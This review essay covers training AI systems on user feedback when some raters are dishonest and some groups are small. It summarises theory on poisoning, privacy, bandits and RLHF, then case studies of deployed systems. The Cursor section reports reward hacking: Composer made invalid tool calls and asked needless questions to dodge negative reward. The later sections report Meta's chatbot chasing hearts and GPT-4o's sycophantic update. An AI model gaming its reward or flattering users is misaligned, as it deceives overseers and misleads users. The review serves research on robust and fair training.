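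A method that protects small groups gives high-loss examples more weight, while a method that resists manipulation gives them less. The operator wants to give the dialect speakers more weight and the dishonest raters less, but can't tell from the losses which cluster is which.

### Why losses can't separate the two groups

One way to train for the worst-off group is to minimise the average loss over the worst 1% of examples, which statisticians call conditional value at risk. Each of those examples gets 100 times its weight in ordinary training, and the rest get none. Suppose the loss is 0.2 for most users and 2.0 for dialect speakers. The dishonest raters can choose how extreme to be, so their loss might be 2.5 or 1.9.

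| Training method | Dishonest raters' loss is 2.5 | Dishonest raters' loss is 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the worst 1% | Learns only from dishonest raters | Learns only from dialect speakers |
| Discard the worst 1%, average the rest | Removes dishonest raters | Removes dialect speakers |
| Discard the worst 2%, average the rest | Removes both | Removes both |
| Discard the worst 1%, train on the next 1% | Learns only from dialect speakers | Learns only from dishonest raters |

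The table covers a single moment in training, and the losses change as the model learns. But dishonest raters who know the method can pick the column that suits them. Discarding 2% is the only option that stops them in both columns, and it also excludes the dialect speakers. *Fairis* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that several parties train together, where an attacker can exploit the rule meant to make the result fair.

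Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in distributionally robust optimization and left open whether any algorithm could be both robust and fair to unknown groups.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) say in *DORO* that they have answered that question positively. Their method, shown in the last row of the table, discards a small share of the highest losses, then trains for the worst-off part of what remains. On a dataset of online comments, its accuracy for the worst-served of 16 groups was 68.0%, against 63.9% for worst-case training without discarding and 64.6% for ordinary training, although the margins of error overlap. The outliers in these tests were ordinary errors in the data, not examples deliberately placed to look less extreme than a minority.

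Their guarantee is also weak in the case that matters here. Let $a_r$ be the rare group's share of the honest data, $c$ the share of corrupted data, and $\sigma^2$ a limit on the average squared loss. Zhai and colleagues proved that the worst-served group's average loss is at most the larger of two quantities. One is three times the loss that their method minimises, and the other is

$$\frac{3\sigma}{a_r}\sqrt{\frac{c}{1-c}}.$$

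With both shares at 1%, this is about $30\sigma$. The guarantee adds nothing here, because the limit on the average squared loss already keeps the average loss of a group with 1% of the data at or below $10\sigma$. The guarantee can become useful only when the corrupted share is below about a ninth of the group's share, or roughly 11 dishonest raters for every 100 dialect speakers.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, obtained a stronger guarantee by changing the kind of shift the model must withstand. They let examples move a limited average distance, instead of letting a small group's weight rise a hundredfold. For a class of linear models, the error from corrupted data then grows only with $\sqrt{c}$. This approach suits gradual change in a population better than it suits a hidden group with quite different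 needs. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) still describes methods that reweight high losses as inherently vulnerable to outliers.

### What no learner can recover from corrupted data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that in some situations even a cleverer algorithm can't find a pattern other than high loss, however much data it has. In their model, an attacker who knows everything about the system replaces a randomly chosen share $c$ of the training examples with anything they like. The learner must choose a classifier that approves or rejects each input, and unfairness is the difference between the two groups' approval rates.

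The proof uses two possible worlds. In the example, some messages contain one of two rare phrases, A or B. In the first world, dialect speakers use phrase A harmlessly and other people use phrase B abusively. In the second world, the phrases are swapped. In either world, the attacker submits fake records from the other until both kinds of record are equally common. The two worlds then produce identical data, so any learner will choose the wrong classifier at least half the time in one of them.

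With 1% dialect speakers and 1% corrupted data, the right classifier in this construction approves about half of the dialect speakers' messages. The wrong one approves none of them, and approves everything from everyone else. In general, the attacker can add at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{c}{2a_r(1-a_r)(1-c)},\ 1\right\}$$

to the gap in approval rates. The same 1% of corrupted data does far more harm when the group is small:

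| Rare group's share | Unavoidable increase in the approval gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.6 |
| 5% | 10.6 |
| 2% | 25.8 |
| 1% | 51.0 |

Overall accuracy needs to fall by only about one point in each row. In a second construction, the attacker adds 50 points to the gap for a 1% group without lowering overall accuracy, so a release gate based on accuracy would not detect the attack. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) reports the same pattern in experiments on four kinds of classifier, where poisoned data made outcomes less equal with little loss in overall performance.

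Konstantinov and Lampert also showed that two natural algorithms come within a constant factor of these limits, so the harm need not be much worse. The limits describe a worst case in which the learner chooses between two classifiers, neither of which takes the user's group as an input. The training data includes group labels, but these don't help because the attacker can fake them too.

In *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful result by allowing different classifiers for different groups and letting each classifier sometimes replace its prediction with a weighted coin flip. If the fairness rule requires equal approval rates across groups, the loss of overall accuracy is then proportional to $c$, which is as good as any learner can do even without a fairness rule. If the rule requires equal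 approval rates only among people who deserve approval, the loss grows with $\sqrt{c}$. Under several stricter rules, the attacker can still force a large loss.

These results protect overall accuracy, which a group of 1% barely affects. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that the information about the small group may be "almost entirely washed out". Dishonest raters can do this, as one of their proofs shows, by copying each dialect speaker's example and giving the copy the opposite label. With 100 originals and 100 copies, no method can do better than chance for that group. If approvals must also be equally reliable in every group, the classifier has to drop to 50% for the other 9,800 users as well.

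### Capping each user's influence

An operator who can't tell good data from bad could limit what any one person's data can do. Differential privacy, which researchers developed to keep personal data from leaking, provides such a limit. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one item and any set $S$ of possible models,

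$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that changing one item hardly changes the probability of any outcome. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies this to poisoning. Changing $k$ items amounts to making $k$ single-item changes in a row, so the limit becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

Suppose training on honest data has a 1% chance of producing a model that repeats a certain false claim, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. One dishonest rater can raise that chance to at most 1.1%, and ten can raise it to at most 2.7%. With 47, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. To keep the limit at 2.7% with all 100 dishonest raters, the operator would need an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. In experiments, Ma and colleagues found that attacks worked once the attacker could change enough items, but private training resisted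 them better than the theory guarantees.

The limit also applies to honest people. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough that 100 colluding raters can hardly change the model, 100 dialect speakers can hardly change it either. The dialect speakers could still benefit from what the model learns from everyone else, but it could learn little of what only they can teach it.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) measured this effect in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500, just under 1% of the data. The usual method of differentially private training shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise.

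| Training | Accuracy on digit 2 (common) | Accuracy on digit 8 (rare) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| Differentially private | 98% | 77% |

Shortening the gradients without adding noise left accuracy on the rare digit at 93%, so most of the damage came from combining the two. A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, too few to average out the noise. Early in ordinary training, the rare digit's average gradient was about 12 units long, against less than 3 for the common digits. A cap of 1 cuts a gradient of 12 to a twelfth of its length, but one of 3 only to a third. The cap therefore removes much of the partial protection that a longer gradient gave a badly served group in the earlier calculation for a single training step.

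They found the same pattern when classifying the mood of 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private training reduced accuracy much more on the African-American English tweets. They had made the task easier by adding an emoji that indicated the mood to most tweets, so the result is weaker evidence about real dialect data than it appears.

Later work confirmed that private training can reduce accuracy much more for some groups than for others, though the smallest group does not always lose the most. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), private training lowered accuracy by 7 points on well-represented classes and by 68 points on a rare one, but on two datasets about people, the minority did not always lose more. The survey *SoK* (2023) reports that another private method,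 which combines noisy votes from several models, affects groups less unevenly, and that existing remedies work in tests but come with no guarantees. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) found that groups with lower accuracy generally had weaker privacy guarantees too.

### Learning from choices when some feedback is false

A live system also chooses which answers to try, and it gets feedback only on those. Theorists call this a bandit problem: in each round, the learner picks one of several options, sees a reward for that option alone, and tries to find the best option without using many rounds on worse ones.

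Standard bandit learners are easy to manipulate. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proves that an attacker who alters rewards can make two popular bandit algorithms pick the attacker's chosen option in almost every round. The total change to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles it. The attacker sees each choice and its true reward before changing the reward, which is far more access than an ordinary user has.

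Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, designed a learner for feedback that is mostly genuine. A few false reports at the start can make an ordinary learner drop the best option permanently. The new learner runs several copies of itself at different speeds. A slow copy takes part in only a random fraction of rounds, so it receives only that fraction of the false feedback. If the total corruption is 100 units and a copy joins one round in 100, it receives about one unit. Slow copies take longer to rule out an option, but when they do, the faster copies drop it too.

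The reward lost to false feedback grows in proportion to the total corruption, and the learner doesn't need to know that total in advance. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that a learner with the best possible performance on honest feedback can't avoid this proportional growth. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved on their method, but *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) still listed defence against an attacker who promotes one chosen option as an open problem.

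All of this assumes that one option is best for everybody, so dialect speakers count only as 1% of the average. A separate learner for dialect speakers could look for the option that suits them, but it would have much less honest feedback to set against the false reports. A hundred units of corruption, which are a small problem over 10,000 rounds, would overwhelm a learner that sees only the dialect speakers' 100 rounds.

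### Making lies unprofitable

Some raters exaggerate their preferences to make the system suit them. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by reporting false preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two existing methods for diverse raters are not strategyproof. One is MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for whichever group is worst off. The other aims for the highest average benefit, and a single strategic rater can make its result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about something that matters to nobody.

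Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that with $k$ raters, any fully strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average benefit, or 20% with five raters. The reason is a classic theorem about voting: under any strategyproof rule, either one voter decides everything or the choice is always between the same two options.

They therefore settled for a method in which raters gain little by lying. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of the response, with an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose 98 raters want a setting of 0, one dialect speaker wants 10, and one dishonest rater reports 1,000. The mean is 10.1, but the median is 0 no matter what the dishonest rater reports or the dialect speaker wants.

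The limit on what a rater can gain by lying halves when each rater supplies four times as many comparisons. This holds only if the operator knows who made each comparison and has varied comparisons from every rater, and if the system can adjust each feature of its responses independently. Even then, the method is designed to maximize average benefit, so it offers nothing specific to a small group. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that training on human feedback can't be fully representative, robust and computationally practical at once, and that current practice gives up some diversity of values.

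### Ways out, and what each one assumes

The impossibility results apply to a learner that has only the corrupted data. An operator can avoid these limits by adding outside information or by restricting what attackers can do.

The simplest restriction is a cap on each account's influence. This stops one prolific attacker from outweighing everyone else, but it depends on accounts being hard to obtain. If the 100 dishonest raters have one account each, the cap allows them as much total influence as the 100 dialect speakers. If each dishonest rater can open ten accounts, it allows them ten times as much. A cap can also hurt honest users who are unusual. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a next-word predictor on posts from 80,000 Reddit users, capping each user's contribution and adding noise. Accuracy fell for people with moderately large vocabularies and rose for those who used very few words,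 because the resulting model favoured the most common words.

Verifying that each account belongs to a different person makes the cap harder to evade, because one attacker can no longer pose as a hundred people. It doesn't stop a hundred real people from colluding. Proof of group membership helps more, because the operator can then give dialect speakers extra weight without giving it to outsiders. This assumes that the operator already knows which groups need protection and that members can prove they belong. Members would have to disclose personal information, and those who couldn't or wouldn't prove their membership would lose the protection. If ten dishonest raters passed the check, they would make up 9% of the group's data and receive the same extra weight as its real members.

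Separate models for separate groups keep the majority's preferences from overriding the minority's, and they stop an attack on one group from spreading to the rest. But attackers who get into a small group supply a larger share of its model's training data. The dishonest raters supply 1% of the whole dataset, but if they all join the dialect group, they supply half of that group's data. At that share, Blum and colleagues' duplicated examples reduce the group's model to chance performance. Separation therefore depends on reliably verifying who belongs to each group. Even without an attack, the smaller model loses whatever it could have learned from other users' data.

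Trusted reference data addresses the problem most directly because it supplies the information the attacker has hidden. In Konstantinov and Lampert's two worlds, one genuine message from a dialect speaker containing either phrase would show which world was real. A random sample of 100 trusted messages from all users would contain neither phrase about 36% of the time. Five trusted messages from dialect speakers would include at least one of the phrases about 97% of the time, since roughly half of their messages contain one.

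Real groups differ in more than one phrase, so an operator would need many more examples, and people who understand the dialect well enough to check them. Zhai and colleagues relied on such data too, choosing the final version of each model by its accuracy on examples with known group labels. None of the selection methods they tried without labels was satisfactory. The protection also covers only groups for which someone has collected examples, so speakers of a dialect the operator has never noticed would still look like attackers.

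## Measurements of deployed systems over time

The experiments described so far used small models, simulated users or both. Companies that run live systems can observe how real users react to each update, and a few have published their results. Nearly all their figures are averages across users. Medicine is the main exception, because hospital records include patients' sex and race, which allows results to be broken down by group.

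### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor makes each live update to its coding agent, Composer, by collecting billions of tokens from users' work with the current version and adjusting all the model's weights. The whole cycle takes only about five hours, so the model trains mostly on reactions to its own recent output. The rewards are still noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress.

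Cursor evaluated the updates to Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users over the same period. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. It also gave no results by programming language or type of project, so the updates could have made Composer worse for teams that work in a rare language.

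The company also described two cases of reward hacking. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid calls. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask the user needless questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Left uncorrected, this would have sharply reduced how often it made edits. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

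Both tricks work because some attempts go unscored. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and an unscored attempt counts as 0. If the chance of success is $p$, a real attempt scores $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. Training then favours avoiding every task that the model would fail more than half the time, and many of those tasks are probably unusual. Avoiding them raises the success rate on scored attempts.

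Cursor had already used the same incentive on purpose in Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. A suggestion then earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that the user accepts it, so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is at least 25%. Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

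The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions. A programmer whose code is hard to predict might now get almost no suggestions, but the acceptance rate would not show this because it is calculated only from the suggestions the model makes.

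Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people who are trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. They add that this holds only if the reward truly captures what users want. The argument is reasonable for failures that users can see and that affect many of them. It is weaker for hidden failures, such as the false booking confirmations in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, and for failures that affect too few people to change an average. Cursor credits monitoring, not users' complaints, with catching the needless questions.

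### What Meta's chatbots learned from their users

Meta has published more detail about the drawbacks of training on approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would attach a heart emoji to a response from the company's assistant. Users do this for only about 0.1% of responses. The team combined the model with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, then gave three versions of the assistant to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts per version.

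| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to a friendly goodbye, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals because users seldom give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to offset this.

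They broke the results down by type of conversation but not by type of user. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Hearts are so rare that results for a small group of users would be unreliable. A group with 1% of a million prompts would give about 10 hearts to the baseline and 13 to the version with the largest gain, a difference that could easily be chance.

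*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a longer series of updates to the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the characters on real conversations and on judgments from trained annotators. Between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, it deployed eight new versions and ran a seven-day A/B test on each. Seven of the eight increased both how widely and how much people used the characters, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

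The exception, version 12, barely changed how widely people used the characters and reduced how much they used them by 2.9%. Meta's reward model had scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted the user traffic, and they now aim to keep the share of higher-scored responses below 65%. They also found that people used a model trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic 10.6% more than one trained on prompts from older versions, which supports Cursor's case for fast updates.

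Han and colleagues used predicted user reactions as a direct reward in training, but Nie and colleagues used them only to help choose training examples. They decided against a direct reward because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Nie's team links this pattern to the sycophancy that OpenAI had reported in ChatGPT.

This study includes one of the few published cases of a live system failing speakers of a particular language. The characters answered some Hindi speakers in English or added unrequested translations. The reward model was biased towards English answers to Hindi prompts, so further training on its scores could have reinforced the fault. Nie and colleagues collected examples of the failure from live traffic and added new comparisons to correct the reward model. On a deliberately hard test set, wrong-language answers fell from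 75% to 1.5%. They do not report how many users the problem affected, when it began or whether an update caused it.

### Better test scores, but not always happier customers

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares a test score with customers' ratings over six versions of a customer-service agent. The agent works in seven regions for Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. An outside AI model inspects the agent's conversations, confirms failures and writes a correction for the first wrong decision in each. Training uses a few hundred of these corrections per update.

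Each version served some customers while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 served the rest. The offline score below averages two percentages from 559 simulated cases: the share the agent completed correctly and the share in which inspection confirmed no failure. Satisfaction is the share of ratings with four or five stars.

| Version | Offline score | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 93.29 | −4.57 |
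| Update 1 | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| Update 2 | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| Update 3 | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| Update 4 | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| Update 5 | 96.07 | +1.73 |

The first update raised the agent's offline score, but the agent fell further behind GPT-5.4 in customer ratings. Few customers left ratings, so some of that change may be due to chance. The last two versions showed no statistically significant difference from GPT-5.4. Changes in traffic and in the surrounding software affected both models in each period, so comparing the agent with GPT-5.4 is fairer than comparing raw ratings across periods.

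An update's offline score determines whether it can go on to live testing, and a gain on one half of the score can offset a loss on the other. The fifth update cut the rate of confirmed failures from 4.11% to 1.97% but also lowered the share of cases completed correctly by 1.07 points. Customer satisfaction was 5.87 points higher than with GPT-5.4 for complaints about food quality, but 3.29 points lower for refunds and compensation. Jiang and colleagues caution that the satisfaction figures rest on few ratings, and they give no results by region or language.

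Updates that don't change a model's weights can also lower performance. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a deployed data-analysis agent whose developers revised its prompts and stored skills over 30 versions. Its average score on a fixed test rose from 78.2 to 89.0, but it fluctuated between versions and peaked at 89.5 in version 19.

### Fairness drift in medicine

Researchers can use hospital records to recalculate a model's performance for each group of patients, even years later. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance drift that differs between groups.

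Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, measured performance drift across 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on cases from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission or pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They ran two versions of each model on the records from 2014 to 2023 and checked the results every quarter. They left one version unchanged and updated the other when its calibration worsened for patients as a whole. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 8 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 8% have the outcome.

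The updates corrected the models' risk scores without retraining the models. Over the decade, the mortality model received two corrections, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. Each correction applied the same rule to every patient's score, so patients with equal scores before a correction also had equal scores after it. A correction therefore could not remove an error that affected only one group.

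The effects on the gaps between groups varied widely:

| Model and measure | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Fell faster for Black patients than for White patients | Both groups gained, but the gap remained |
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Gap grew | Gap returned almost to its starting size |
| Mortality, accuracy by sex | Gap grew | Gap grew less |
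| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Gap grew | No clear effect |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Worsened for men, so the gap narrowed | Men gained more than women, so the gap was wider than without updates in later years |

The last row shows the influence of a large majority, as men made up 91% of cases. The updates widened the gap by repairing the predictions for men, without making those for women worse. An operator who kept the gap small by refusing the updates would have left men worse off with no benefit to women.

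Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of how well a model works for a group. At the start, all three models were 9 to 13 points more accurate for women than for men, probably because women had fewer complications and therefore fewer false alarms. But the share of actual complications detected was 14 points lower for women than for men in the readmission model and 18 points lower in the pneumonia model.

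The clearest case of uneven improvement involved a rare outcome rather than a demographic group. Updating the readmission model restored its overall accuracy, but it then detected a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start. Only about 9% of cases ended in readmission, so a one-point gain in accuracy on the other 91% could offset a loss of nearly ten points on the readmissions.

Davis and colleagues ran their models on past records, so no doctor acted on the predictions. The study therefore measures the effects of a changing world and of model updates, but it cannot detect a feedback loop. Even with so many operations, it had too few cases per quarter to analyse patients who were neither Black nor White.

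When a disease becomes more or less common, some fairness measures can change even if the model stays the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a disease that becomes more common in one group while its symptoms stay the same. The model will then flag a different share of that group, but its error rates among the sick and among the healthy will not change. In Davis and colleagues' pneumonia model, the error rate among patients without pneumonia rose faster for Black patients, so changes in how common pneumonia was cannot fully explain that drift.

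Auditors can also easily misjudge whether an update has narrowed a gap. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which the old model has no gap between two groups and the updated one has a gap of 5 points. With samples of 500 and 2,000 people, chance alone makes the old model appear to have a gap of about 2 points, because a chance difference in either direction counts as a positive gap. The audit therefore finds an average increase of only 3 points. Averaging ten such audits does not remove this error, but it makes the wrong answer look more precise. Ceross and Zhu recommend publishing each group's results, since a gap can also shrink because the better-served group gets worse.

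Such monitoring is still uncommon. *KAISEN* (2026) reports that few studies have used standard change-detection methods to track fairness in clinical AI over time, and describes its own attempt as an initial probe.

### Feedback loops in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose films, products or posts for each user, have learned from users' choices for much longer than chatbots have. Popular items appear most often in the data, so the systems recommend them more. Users then choose some of the items they see, which makes popular items even more common in the data.

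Accepting recommendations can change what the system records about a person whose tastes haven't changed. Suppose that 80 of the 100 films in someone's history are niche films, and the person then accepts 20 popular recommendations. The niche share falls from 80% to 67%, and the next recommendations are more conventional. Users with majority tastes lose less, because they would have liked most of the popular films.

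*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated repeated rounds of recommendation and found that the feedback loop generally affected minority-group users more. In *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), Mansoury tested three recommendation methods on MovieLens 1M, a public collection of film ratings. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round. Mansoury warns that the majority's preferences could dominate the minority's and make the two groups look alike.

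The starting ratings came from real people, but the choices in later rounds were simulated. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) also cites simulations as its evidence that the loop amplifies popularity. Real users can search for what they want, ignore recommendations or leave. These studies therefore support the mechanism but don't measure its strength in a live service.

### Tracking chatbots from outside

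Outsiders can track changes in a company's model by asking it the same questions at different times, though they cannot run A/B tests on it. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at identifying prime numbers and at writing code that ran without edits. Many people took these results as proof that OpenAI had degraded the model.

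The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found changed behaviour, not lost ability. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 non-prime numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on primes alone and one that never does scores 0%, but both score 50% on a balanced test. On the coding task, the newer GPT-4 added explanatory text around its code. The test counted this as a failure without checking whether the code was correct.

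The critique is convincing about ability, but the change still mattered to users. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a change in behaviour can break a product built on the model even if the ability remains, and for that product's users the result is a negative flip. Another early project, *ChatLog* (2023), recorded ChatGPT's answers daily and monthly to capture changes between named versions, but did not try to explain them.

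Cost has limited this kind of tracking. In 2025, a project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day, but it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that costs about 14 cents a year per model with hourly checks. It sends the model the letter "x" and records the probabilities of the most likely next pieces of text. These probabilities normally fluctuate around a stable average, so a lasting jump suggests that something has changed. In tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of additional training.

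Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software sends requests to a model, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or slightly under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

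A suspected change could come from new weights, new instructions to the model or just new hardware. The method also cannot determine whether answers improved or got worse, in rare cases or common ones. It covers only developer services that reveal these probabilities, not consumer chat apps that learn from their users.

### Changes, users and outcomes missing from the records

The companies could supply much of the missing information about changes to their models. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each general model name currently referred to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while it replaced the model behind it several times. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering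 their requests was the one in the published safety tests. Six had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or competing uses in ways that could discourage independent testing.

Even a well-run A/B test includes only people who still use the product, so it misses those who left after bad experiences with earlier versions. Meta's seven-day tests were also too short to reveal disparity amplification. And because each new version becomes the baseline for the next test, small losses can accumulate unnoticed. If eight updates each lowered a group's satisfaction by one point, each drop might look like noise, but the total would be eight points. Comparing every version with the same fixed reference would reveal that total. Jiang and colleagues came closest to this by running GPT-5.4 alongside every version of their agent.

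Live systems often record a reaction instead of the outcome that matters. A programmer may keep an edit because it works or because nobody has found the bug yet. In medicine, acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose that 20 of 100 high-risk patients would develop pneumonia, but the model's warning leads to extra care that prevents 10 of those cases. The recorded risk is then 10%. A model updated on those records would learn the lower figure, and the hospital might then withdraw the care that had reduced the risk.

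## Incidents: when learning from users went wrong

Companies rarely explain a failed update unless the failure was public. When they do, five facts matter most: which signal the system learned from, who skewed that signal, what tests had shown beforehand, who noticed the problem, and how long it took to undo.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

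This was a batch update, one of five major ones since GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. OpenAI's engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model and test it. This time the changes included fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Nobody had attacked the system, but honest users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

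Invented numbers show how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings carry a share $w$ of the total weight, the candid answer leads by

$$0.2(1-w) - 0.4w = 0.2 - 0.6w.$$

Training favours the candid answer as long as $w$, the weight on ratings, is below one third. Moving a fifth of the total weight to ratings leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.08, but moving another fifth of the total puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.04.

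OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change may have contributed. But in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the *New York Times* reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI's teams found the cause was training that put too much weight on conversations users liked. Neither account mentions an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

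It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI apparently hadn't used ratings this way before, despite collecting them for years. But OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Perhaps only their use as a separate reward was new.

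The AI researcher Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimize the simplest one. Lambert also quotes fellow researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. With thumbs ratings in a chat product, the same person always does both.

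### Why the release tests passed it

OpenAI's offline tests before the release generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

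They also describe how OpenAI chose the model. Engineers built many candidates and gave the few with the best intelligence and safety scores to some users in an A/B test. A version known internally as HH won because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

That result was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which partly repeated the signal the model had trained on. A model that had learned to please raters would therefore tend to do well on it. Choosing the best-liked of several candidates after training selected for pleasing raters again.

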